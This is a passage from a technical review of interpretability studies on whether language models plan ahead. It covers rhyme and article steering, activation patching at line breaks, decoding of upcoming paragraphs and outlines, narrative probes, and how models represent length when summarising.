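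Results in other languages also suggest that planning is patchy. In Spanish, where the noun decides between "el" and "la", recall of "la" never exceeded 60%, and changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because the models had few such features active. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, swapping the noun features of one sentence for those of another produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with the tasks that matter most for predicting their training text.

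Experiments on the choice between "a" and "an" gave similar results in a wider range of models. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models at the end of a question, for example away from "eye" and towards "heart". In all of them, the choice of article shifted towards the one the new noun required. However, when the question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the new noun much less often than a question about the new noun would have.

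They also tried the verb task on Gemma3 27B, where the results were less clear than those for the articles. Steering from the answer 3 towards the answer 1 changed the number in only about 9% of cases. But when they put "is" into the prompt by hand, the model never wrote "1", so the changed verb alone can't explain the changed number. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in about half of the cases but never changed the number to 3. A representation of the number 3 that controlled both words should have changed both, so steering in this direction may have affected only the choice between singular and plural.

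### Qwen3 models find the rhyme late

Couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the rhyme is typically several words away when the second line begins. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 985 first lines on varied topics. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel sound count as rhymes.

They traced the rhyming words back through the transcoder features and found a mechanism unlike Haiku's. The larger models showed little sign of planning a rhyme when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active and caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line. Attention then brought over features for the rhyming sound, such as "-ayed", which eventually led to a word such as "laid". Boosting the features that mark the approaching end made all but the smallest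 model rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing them reduced the share of lines that rhymed from 100% to below 20%.

A test for forward planning suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, not far below their normal rhyming rate. This shows that the sound features help determine the last word.

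The test for backward planning used the original second line and the one the model wrote under steering, each with its last word removed. The steered model then had to supply the last word for both. If the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should find that rhyme more easily there than in the original line. It did about equally well with both, even though steering had changed the words in between. In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed those words more than random sampling did.

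There were exceptions, mostly in the larger models. A few couplets depended on a feature for one particular word, such as "night", which was already active when the model wrote "in the". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in fragments of children's stories and checked whether the word appeared, whether the text stayed coherent and whether the words before it had changed to fit it. Some outputs met all three conditions, with phrases like "a recurring dream", but even in the 14B model these made up only about 10%. If these cases involve planning, the model is planning only a phrase rather than a whole line.

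### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues used a cheaper method that needs no transcoder, and they reached a much broader conclusion. Their models came from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. To steer from family 1 to family 2, they computed

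$$s_{1\to 2}=m\,\bigl(\bar{h}_{2}-\bar{h}_{1}\bigr),\qquad m=1.5$$

where $\bar{h}_1$ and $\bar{h}_2$ are the average hidden states at one layer and position over 85 first lines from each family. They added $s_{1\to 2}$ to the hidden state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and position where steering worked best.

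With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

Maar and colleagues studied the words in between with a regeneration test. They removed the last word of a second line and gave the rest back to the model without the first line. The model no longer has a rhyme to match, so it will tend to pick a rhyming word only if the line itself suggests one. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", it might add "trick", which rhymes with "brick" in the missing first line. They compared how often the model chose such endings with the average for the other nine rhyme families. Every model beat that baseline, and lines written under steering did almost as well for their new rhyme as normal lines did for theirs. Maar and colleagues call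 implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards.

A model that doesn't plan its rhymes could also pass the regeneration test. If it ends a line as soon as a rhyming word fits, it would end this one with "trick" because the word happens to fit after "enduring every". The test cuts the line at that point, so "trick" is a likely ending even though the model didn't choose the earlier words to lead to it. Topic could also make the rhyme likely without planning, since a first line that ends in "bright" may be about the stars, and a second line about the stars may well end in "night". The steered lines mostly control for topic because their first lines still belong to the old rhyme, but they don't control for where the line stops. A better test would cut steered and unsteered lines after the same number of words and compare how likely each makes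 the new rhyme.

Other measurements are harder to explain as improvisation. Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge four words before the rhyme, and the new phrase suits "light". A model that looked up the rhyme only at the last moment could not fit the earlier words to it.

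In Gemma2 9B, much of this influence passes through two attention heads. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues removed the steering and patched in only the outputs these two heads would have produced with it. This recovered 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the model's preference between the old and new wording. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain points, usually near its end. Hanna and Ameisen found something quite similar in Qwen3. In both models, the rhyme mostly affects the last phrase, and the evidence for planning a whole line is much weaker.

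Jacopin questions whether steering is comparable across models, because the length of the steering vector ranges from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier might therefore steer one model weakly and another strongly. The vector is a difference between two averages from the same model, so it already has a natural scale, which weakens this objection. Still, his replication gives some reason for caution, since contrastive steering halved the rhyming rate of Llama 3.2 3B but raised that of Gemma 2 2B by 20 percentage points.

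### The last word and the line break

In Haiku, the position where steering worked was the line break. Maar and colleagues steered every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui examined this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word the model would write. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did much better than one at the first token of the second line. This advantage grew with model size in all three families, from 0.11 to 0.38 in Gemma-3, though it was indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight positions later, about the usual distance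 to the rhyme, did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test which models used this information. They paired first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, one position at a time, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs of lines and 20 samples per pair at each layer.

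In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers and then lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth and redirected 63% of the rhymes at layer 33. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect. Even when Ma and Rui replaced its state at all layers at once, they redirected at most 7% of rhymes in those models, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B and they redirected only 2% of its rhymes. The probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in Llama, so the presence of the information doesn't explain the difference either.

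They traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three heads at the line break attend almost exclusively to the last word of the first line. Patching single heads had no measurable effect, but patching the five heads that attended most strongly to the last word redirected 46% of the rhymes. A stricter version, which isolated the path from the last word through these heads to the line break, redirected 57%, or about 90% of the 63% redirected by replacing the whole hidden state. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, and the 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui tested steering on more data and found the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

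Jacopin looked for Haiku's mechanism in smaller models and did not find it. He steered at the line break, using four combinations of model and transcoder, and collected 8,640 lines. In one Gemma 2 2B setup, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", but it did not affect the rhyme. He also replaced Gemma 2 2B's whole state at the line break with its state from a poem that differed only in the rhyme word. The rhyme changed to match in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. The two states differed measurably, so the line break held some information about the rhyme word that the model did not use to choose the rhyme.

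### Changing a plan or changing its input

The patched run of the "fright" couplet continued "and hoped that someone would appear". This would happen whether or not the model plans. If it plans, the patch changes the rhyme it has planned. If it improvises, it would write "and hoped that someone would" and then attend to the end of the first line for the sound to match. The sound there would be that of "fear" instead of "fright", because editing the hidden state of the first line's last word has much the same effect as editing the prompt.

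Successful steering or patching at the last word is therefore poor evidence of a plan, contrary to Maar and colleagues' argument that successful steering implies forward planning. The model's representation of a word includes its sound, which the model would need even if it chose every rhyme at the last moment. The effect on the words in between, as in "bathed in a golden light", is better evidence. Even there, the model may be using only the sound it has to match, without representing a particular final word.

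Moving to the line break only partly solves the problem. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B may copy only the sound of the last word. If so, the line break just relays the input, and the model doesn't choose an ending there. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model reads the line break in normal generation or responds to it only after a patch. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed well when either one was available, but not when both were blocked. The line break therefore contains usable information about the rhyme without any patch, though the model can also rhyme without it.

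A sharper test is whether steering can favour one word over another that rhymes with it. "Night" and "light" both rhyme with "tight", so a steering vector that only changed the rhyme sound could not favour one over the other. Maar and colleagues tried this by steering at the line break, using only one first line. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. The experiment was small, but it is among the better evidence that an open model can represent a particular rhyme word ahead of time.

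In a similar test, researchers injected the "green" feature into Haiku, which then wrote "green" even though this broke the rhyme, usually at the end of a line that suited the word. The feature must have represented an ending, because if it had only altered the model's record of how the first line ended, Haiku should have produced a rhyme for "green", such as "seen". Strong steering could have imposed an ending that Haiku would never have planned by itself, but Haiku's own "rabbit" features worked in the same way when the researchers suppressed them.

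Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from the position they edited and the outcome they measured.

| Study | What the researchers changed | How they judged the result | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Sound features at the end of the first line | New rhyme; whether the new line makes it easier to reach | The rhyme changes in larger models, but the new line does not help |
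| Maar and colleagues | Hidden state at the last word or line break, whichever works best | New rhyme; last word regenerated without the first line | The rhyme changes in most models, and the line suggests it more than chance |
| Ma and Rui | Hidden state at each position separately | New rhyme only | The last word matters in most models, the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Features or hidden state at the line break of small models | New rhyme only | Almost no change in the rhyme |

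In all three studies of larger Qwen3 models, information from the end of the first line determines the rhyme. Maar and colleagues call this forward planning, as do Hanna and Ameisen, while Ma and Rui describe it as conditioning on the rhyme word. Ma and Rui's description seems more accurate because it does not assume that the model has chosen anything yet.

The disagreement about backward planning is more substantial, since two of the studies tested the same family of models and reached different conclusions. The regeneration test removes the first line, so it can detect even a slight hint in the second line, but it can also pick up bias from where the model stopped. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which could mask a slight hint. But their models still missed the new rhyme more than half the time, so a line that led up to it could have raised the success rate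 considerably. Both results would make sense if Qwen3 occasionally prepares a closing phrase but rarely builds a whole line around its rhyme. Ma and Rui's results can't settle the question, because their prompts supplied the first few words of the second line and they scored only the rhyme.

### The carrot couplet in a newer model

Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improves with model size before backward planning does, and they suggest a reason. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of an existing text. If it wrongly expects "a", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still go on to predict "accountant". A model that learns from its own outputs through reinforcement learning has to continue from any wrong word it writes, so it may face more pressure to plan. If so, recent models would be the most interesting to test, because they undergo a lot of reinforcement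 learning.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method uses two other language models. One turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from those paragraphs. They trained the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. For the hidden state at the line break, the text mentioned a rabbit several times.

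Such a text does not prove that there was a plan, because these explanations sometimes contain false details. The researchers therefore edited it, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They turned both versions back into hidden states and used the difference between them to steer Opus at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, no lines ended with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd. For example, one ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

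This is good evidence that the state at the line break can influence the last word in a larger model. The evidence for backward planning is weaker. The edited line given as an example, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", keeps the first five words of the original and changes only the adjective and the noun. The comparison works as well with a mouse as with a rabbit, so the model had little reason to restructure the line. A word that fits the comparison badly, as "habit" did in Haiku, would have been a better choice. The change to the hidden state was also large, since "rabbit" disappeared only when the added vector was at least half as long as the hidden state.

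Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the state at the line break with the reconstruction of the "mouse" text, which should be a more precise intervention than adding a direction. This consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku but had no effect in Opus. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at a different layer, that it may extend over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The Opus result makes it less certain that the model planned its rhyme in advance, although *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's public announcement of the method, presents the couplet simply as a case of such planning.

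## How much of the next paragraph or the whole outline is present in advance?

Planning is harder to test for in a paragraph than in a rhyme, because a paragraph can treat its subject in many acceptable ways and no single word shows whether the model planned it. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how much of the coming text they can decode from a hidden state, which tests for planning under the weak definition. They can often recover the subject of the next paragraph and a few of its details. For a whole document, they recover little beyond the subject, which is usually already in the prompt.

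### Moving a paragraph break into an empty prompt

Gemma 2 9B writes the blank line between two paragraphs as a single token, which makes that token a convenient place to look for information about the next paragraph before the model starts writing it. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma to write about one topic and then another. They collected 1,000 such texts from 20 pairs of topics and saved the token's hidden states at every layer.

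They then gave Gemma an almost empty prompt, consisting of a start marker and a double newline, and replaced the hidden states at that newline with the saved ones. The new prompt contains nothing else about the second topic, so if the model writes about it, the information must have come from the transplanted states.

The researchers used an embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors, to compare the results with the original paragraphs. The average cosine distance from the original was 0.973 without the transplant and 0.214 with it, where 0 means that the two vectors point the same way.

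This comparison favours the transplant, because the final layer's hidden state determines the next token, and one well-chosen word can reveal a topic. The researchers therefore added baselines that used no transplant but revealed the first one or two tokens of the real paragraph. One token reduced the distance to 0.616 and two reduced it to 0.303. The transplant reduced it further, but two tokens were enough to achieve most of that reduction.

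In informal tests, the transplant worked less well on more specific topics. For a paragraph on alternative energy storage, the model wrote general remarks about alternative energy sources, and for one on astrophysics, it wrote about artificial intelligence. A test with renewable energy went better, although all three continuations opened with a disclaimer that the original paragraph did not have. Two of them then turned to renewable energy, so in those cases the hidden states must have contained information about the topic as well as the first word.

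### Two ways to decode the next paragraph

In 2025, Pochinkov and colleagues applied the transplant to a more varied set of texts and added a second method. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, write up to a million documents from prompts that specified a type of text, a title, some topics and an approximate length. They call any method that decodes the next paragraph from the hidden states a ParaScope.

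The transplant became the Continuation ParaScope. It needs no training, since the model itself turns the hidden states into text. The second method uses SONAR, a text autoencoder. SONAR's encoder turns a short passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns such a vector back into nearly the same passage. The researchers fitted a linear map from the paragraph break to the SONAR vector of the paragraph that followed:

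$$\hat z = W\tilde r + b$$

Here $\tilde r$ contains the normalised outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers, and $\hat z$ is the predicted vector. The map was trained on 100,000 examples. SONAR's decoder then turned $\hat z$ into a readable paragraph.

They again compared the decoders with a model that saw only the first tokens of the real paragraph, this time 1, 5 or 10. For a section headed "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup", the five-token version saw only the formatting marks and the words "Simple Recipe for an". The scale ran from text generated from a blank prompt up to regeneration, in which Llama got the whole prompt and all the earlier paragraphs and wrote the next one again.

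The table gives average cosine similarities (higher is better) and GPT-4o-mini's scores for how well the subject and details matched. Some of the scores for five revealed tokens come from an earlier post on the same work, *ParaScopes do language models plan the upcoming paragraph*.

| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer | At least moderate detail in common |
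|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Transplanted paragraph break | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 55% | 17% |
| Regeneration from the full text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The linear map is better at recovering the subject, and the transplant is better at recovering details. For a paragraph that began "Understanding your migraine triggers", the linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about migraine, while the transplant produced a fluent one about sleep. For a paragraph about a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015, the linear map produced one about a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019. The transplant produced a template with blanks for the year, the place and even the field, so it recovered the kind of paragraph but not its subject. Each decoder recovers information that the other does not, so neither recovers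 everything in the hidden states.

Pochinkov and colleagues describe the decoders as equivalent to seeing about five tokens of the future. This means that a decoder's output resembles the real paragraph about as closely as text generated from that paragraph's first five tokens, not that the model has planned its next five tokens. The comparison is also uneven, because the model that continues from the five tokens is given neither the prompt nor the earlier paragraphs, whereas the hidden state at the paragraph break comes from a network that has processed all of them.

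A better control would use a separate model to predict the paragraph from the preceding text. Such a predictor might do well, because the high score for regeneration shows that the preceding text largely determines what Llama will write at the low sampling temperature used here. The linear map's score is only 56% of the way from the blank-prompt score to the regeneration score. The hidden state may therefore contain nothing about the next paragraph beyond a partial summary of the text so far.

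### An outline decoded from the end of the prompt

The same study includes one of the few direct attempts to decode a whole document's structure before the model starts writing. Pochinkov and colleagues had a much larger Llama model condense each document Llama-3.2-3B had written into an outline of four or five numbered points, with at most two short subpoints per point. They encoded each outline as a vector with SONAR and trained a linear map to predict that vector from the hidden states at the newline after the prompt. SONAR then decoded the prediction into an outline, which GPT-4o-mini compared with the real one.

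The decoded outline had at least a minor subject match with the real one in 61% of cases and at least a moderate match in 54%. It shared at least minimal detail with the real one in only 24%, compared with 57% when the same method predicted the next paragraph. These standards are low, since two outlines count as a moderate match if their subjects are as close as history and archaeology, and one shared concept is enough for minimal detail.

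The decoded outlines behind these scores varied widely in accuracy. For a document about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about three and a half feet tall, the outline began with the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs" and went on to dinosaurs of the second, third and fifth centuries. The outline for a document about student loans began with "1st Grade School Expenditure" and later repeated "Increased Expenditure" more than a dozen times. The outline for a text on waterfowl was much better. It had the right birds and ocean, and it ended with a point on monitoring and conservation.

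The subject match is very weak evidence of a plan because the prompt already gave the title and the topics. Anyone who read a prompt for an article on *Homo floresiensis* would expect the outline to be about an early human species. The prompt alone would probably supply the right subject far more often than 54% of the time, so the decoder probably lost information that was in the prompt. Pochinkov and colleagues report no prompt-only baseline. An obvious one would encode the prompt with SONAR and train the same kind of linear map from that vector to the outline's vector. Only details that this baseline could not predict would be evidence that the model had added information beyond the prompt.

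Llama may still have had an outline despite the poor results, because SONAR works on short passages and a list of five points with subpoints may be too much for one vector. Gemma 3 27B produced the outlines that set the upper limit by reading the finished documents, and those outlines did not pass through SONAR, so some of the shortfall may come from the decoder. The endless repetition of "Increased Expenditure" looks more like a SONAR failure than a plan for an article. Pochinkov and colleagues still lean towards thinking that such a small model does not plan a whole outline in advance, mainly because of their timing results.

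### Stories that the prompt leaves open

Prompts that leave the content open make it easier to tell a plan from a summary of the instructions. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 500 stories from each of four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, using the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, picked out 23,355 main events, or about 12 per story. It gave each event one or more labels for whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of three human readers accepted 92% of the chosen events.

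At the end of each event, the researchers trained probes to predict the labels of the next event and of later ones. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when the events that have a label get the highest predicted probabilities. For the next event, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.75, or 0.19 to 0.28 above a constant guess. In all four models, the probes stayed significantly better than guessing for at least four events ahead. By the weak definition, the models planned about a third of a story in advance.

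A comparison with the text itself casts doubt on that conclusion. Jung and colleagues used a separate embedding model to represent the story so far, either by embedding the whole text or by averaging the vectors of its successive parts, and trained the same kind of probe on each version. For the next event, probes on the hidden states beat both versions in every model, by 0.04 to 0.09. For later events, they never significantly beat both. A story that has dwelt on its characters' feelings will probably continue to do so, and a probe can detect that from either the hidden states or the text embeddings.

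The three labels are very coarse, so these probes might miss a specific plan that the model already represents, such as the hero drowning. For what the probes can detect, the result suggests that the hidden states reveal more than the text does about the next event, but little more about the rest of the story.

The researchers also steered one of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B, along the direction that the probe used to predict changes between characters. Strong steering raised or lowered the share of these events as intended, but made the stories somewhat worse. Similar steering did not work in a pilot with Gemma, even though Gemma had the highest probing scores of the four models. The researchers steered at every token, so OLMo may have favoured social material from moment to moment without changing any decision about later events.

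### When the next topic appears

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears. Again using Gemma-2-9B and prompts with two contrasting topics, they transplanted the hidden states of individual tokens up to ten positions before or after the paragraph break. This time the prompt told the model not to name the topics, so that the opening words would not reveal them. For each position, they generated 64 continuations and compared them with the original paragraphs.

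In one text, Gemma wrote about blockchain and then about ancient Mayan architecture. Hidden states from the end of the blockchain paragraph almost never produced text about architecture, but the state at the blank line usually did. Across 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

The researchers tested which layers carry the topic of the next paragraph, using one pair of texts, one continuing with kidney disease and the other with monster trucks. At the paragraph break, they combined the lower-layer activations from one text with the upper-layer activations from the other, and moved the boundary up through Gemma's 42 layers. Swapping the first 25 or so layers barely changed the continuation. The topic depended mostly on layers 25 to 35, with a further jump at the final layer, which sets the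 first word. Later tokens can get the topic from the break only through attention, so the attention heads at about that depth probably pick it up. One pair of topics is not enough to establish the exact range.

Pochinkov and colleagues also inserted blank lines where the model had not written any. A break placed five tokens too early gave a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, nearly as high as a natural break and far above the 0.12 of ordinary tokens nearby. So the blank line itself seems to prompt the model to bring in the next topic. The effect varied a lot between texts, and they conclude that it occurs in some cases but not in general.

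They describe Gemma as fairly myopic, planning each paragraph just before writing it. The transplant is poorly suited to finding earlier plans because it shows what the model would write next from a given hidden state. A state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain should produce more text about blockchain, even if it also contains a plan to discuss the Maya afterwards. The linear map does not have this bias, because it could be trained to ignore the current sentence. A fairer test would apply the map to tokens well before the paragraph break and use the following paragraph as the target.

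Another difficulty is that the prompts specify both topics, so Gemma doesn't have to carry the second one through the first paragraph. It can attend to the prompt when it reaches the blank line. The transplant removes the prompt, so it detects only what the model has copied into one position. The jump at the break most likely marks when Gemma copies the topic from the prompt, rather than when it chooses that topic. To find out when a model decides what comes next, the experiment would need prompts that leave the second topic open.

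The earlier post on ParaScopes suggests a stricter standard for planning. If a model represents where its text should end up, it ought to steer back towards that point after a disturbance, while a model that only follows learned routines from one state to the next may drift somewhere else. The post describes the results for Llama as closer to the second case. The experiments do not really test this, since none of them disturbs a text partway through and checks whether the model returns to an ending it had already represented.

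### How far ahead information reaches

*Internal Planning in Language Models* compared grammar and path-finding tasks, and its results suggested that how far ahead a model plans can depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues trained small transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-3, on each task. An auxiliary network compressed all the hidden states from the prompt, except those of the last layer, into one of 256 codes. A second network compressed the final hidden state at each later position into one of 64 codes. Each network learned only to reconstruct its own input, so neither could learn to predict the output from the prompt, as a powerful probe trained to predict the future text might.

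The researchers then counted how often each prompt code $a$ occurred together with each later code $b$, and calculated their mutual information:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This value is zero if the prompt code contains no information about the later one. The codes discard most of the detail in the hidden states, so only comparisons within a task are meaningful.

On the grammar task, the prompt code was most informative about the first output token, and its mutual information with later tokens fell to about a fifth of that level within ten tokens. A model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline.

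In the path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections in a small network of numbered nodes, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. On short paths, with two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt code was more informative about the second node than about the first, so the information did not fade steadily. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. They also note that the second node is less uncertain. In these puzzles, only two connections lead to the goal, while at least four lead away from the start.

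Each puzzle had two correct paths and at least one decoy that led nowhere. To see whether the model represented the correct path it did not take, the researchers divided the prompt code's information about that path by its information about a decoy. They compared models trained in the ordinary way with models trained to predict several tokens at once.

| Task | Training | Information about the unused path relative to a decoy | Puzzles solved |
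|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 means that the hidden states contain more information about the unused solution than about the dead end. The ratio would exceed 1 even if the model never compared two complete routes before picking one. Until the model commits to a path, the first node of either correct path is a good continuation, so a well-trained model must give both some probability. It also has to work out which nodes connect to the goal, and these include the nodes on the unused path.

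Measuring mutual information avoids the error that a trained probe can introduce, but mutual information is still a correlation and would also be high in the example of counting by twos.

In worked reasoning, exact words are also predictable only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes probes that predicted up to eight later tokens in a chain of thought. The correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half of the time for the next two positions. Accuracy generally declined after that, especially on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. This does not rule out a rough plan, since a model could represent the steps of an argument in advance without their exact wording.

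### Does planning strengthen as the text grows?

A short horizon early in a response could also mean that the model has a plan but soon changes it. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, set out a Bayesian account along these lines. Let $I$ be the text so far and $s$ a complete response. For a given kind of task, the model's beliefs about the response follow

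$$P(s\mid I)\propto P(I\mid s)\,P(s)$$

The prior $P(s)$ describes which responses the model would expect for such a task in general, and $P(I\mid s)$ measures how well a response fits this particular text. Yan and colleagues argue that a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the language a model has internalised. The model is then unsure which responses fit, so the prior dominates and its first plan may be poor. As the model writes, its own text makes up more of the context, so it becomes clearer which responses fit, and the plan shifts and then settles. On this account, an early hidden state predicts later text badly because the model has since revised its plan.

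In the first of two experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B guessed the heights of random people in the UK. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 numbers, starting each sequence from a different height and always choosing the most likely token. At each comma, Yan and colleagues fitted a regression from the hidden state to the number eight tokens later, the third number after the comma. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, rose as the sequences went on, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen. At any stage, predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead.

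The rise fits their account, but a simpler explanation is that the model may have fallen into a repeating pattern, as models easily do when they always pick the most likely token. The next numbers could then be predicted from a few recent ones. A regression on those recent numbers alone would show how much the hidden states add. The researchers also fitted each regression to only 69 examples, each with more than 3,500 input values. They used a method that discourages overfitting, but they describe $R^2$ as a measure of fit, and a test on new sequences would be more convincing.

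The second experiment tested whether a model starts biased and then corrects itself. The researchers drew 64 numbers from a normal distribution and asked the model to continue the sample. They then showed it only the 64 numbers it had written and asked it to continue those. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own. With a true mean of 50, the averages were 43.7 and 49.2. But with a mean of −30, Llama's average was closer to the true mean after the real sample, and for Qwen the difference between the two conditions was never significant. The experiment also measured only what the models wrote, so a first number that is too low may come from a bad plan or from no plan.

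Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested free text. If their account applies there, decoders such as the ParaScopes should recover more of the next paragraph at the eighth break in a document than at the first. Dong and colleagues found a different pattern with their probes, whose accuracy dipped in the middle of a response and recovered towards the end. The existing data would allow a comparison between early and late breaks, because Llama's documents averaged about ten paragraphs each. The comparison would need a control that uses only the text, because later paragraphs are probably easier to predict from the text alone.

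## Does a model choose the content and order of a summary before writing it?

It is easier to study how a model chooses content for a summary than for an open-ended article, because the source document limits the options. If a report contains ten facts and the summary may have only two sentences, a researcher can list what the model could have picked. But it is still hard to show that the model chose before writing, because it can use the document throughout and so could still be choosing facts as it goes. Researchers have learned a good deal about what models put in summaries and how written plans affect those summaries, but they have done very little to test whether a model settles the content in its hidden states before it starts.

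### Four decisions behind a summary

A model could decide at least four things before it starts a summary: what to include, in what order, at what length, and which facts to group together. It might also decide only some of these early, such as the opening fact and a rough length, and leave the rest until it is writing. To show that the model made a decision early, an experimenter would have to change a hidden state before the summary begins, without changing the document, and see a specific change later in the summary.

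| Decision | What should change if the model decided early |
|---|---|
| Content | A different fact appears in the summary |
| Order | The same facts appear in a different order |
| Length | The summary ends sooner or later, without any further intervention |
| Grouping | Facts that shared a sentence or paragraph move apart, or separate facts come together |

Length has been tested directly, but there seem to be no published tests of this kind for content, order or grouping. The attempt to decode outlines from Llama's hidden states used articles written from a title and a list of topics, so the model had no source text to select from. *Beyond Scores*, published in 2026, applies activation patching to models that rate summaries, not models that write them.

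### A running count of tokens

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families shorten single sentences. They recorded the outputs of each model's layers as it wrote its $n$-th token, and trained a small network to predict $n$ from those outputs. Predictions from the second layer's attention output were the most accurate, with an $R^2$ above 0.9 in nearly every case.

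This shows that the model represents how much it has written, which is different from how much it will write. A model that generates text without a plan also needs to track its position in the text.

The researchers then multiplied the most informative units in that layer by various factors as the model wrote. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, negative factors lengthened the summaries and positive ones shortened them. With a factor of −10, a seven-word summary about a footballer grew to 19 words and repeated most of the original sentence. Scaling the least informative units had almost no effect, so the change in length depended on which units were scaled.

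However, Moon and colleagues scaled the units at every output token, and they could not control the length when they scaled them only at the first. The units therefore seem to matter throughout the summary, perhaps as a running count that helps the model decide when to stop. The model could still store a target length at the end of the prompt, where the researchers did not intervene.

The clearest results also came from prompts that stated the required length, which left the model little to decide. Without a stated length, scaling by positive factors did not shorten the summaries. In models with a newer form of attention, scaling controlled length effectively only after the researchers fine-tuned the models.

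### Which topics survive in ten words

The best evidence on content comes from the summaries themselves. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how 13 models summarised clinical trial abstracts, meeting transcripts and sections of research papers in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. It assumes that models drop the least important information first when they have less space.

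To track what the summaries left out, the researchers used GPT-4o to write questions that summaries of each kind of document typically answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. The researchers then measured what share of those claims each summary supported.

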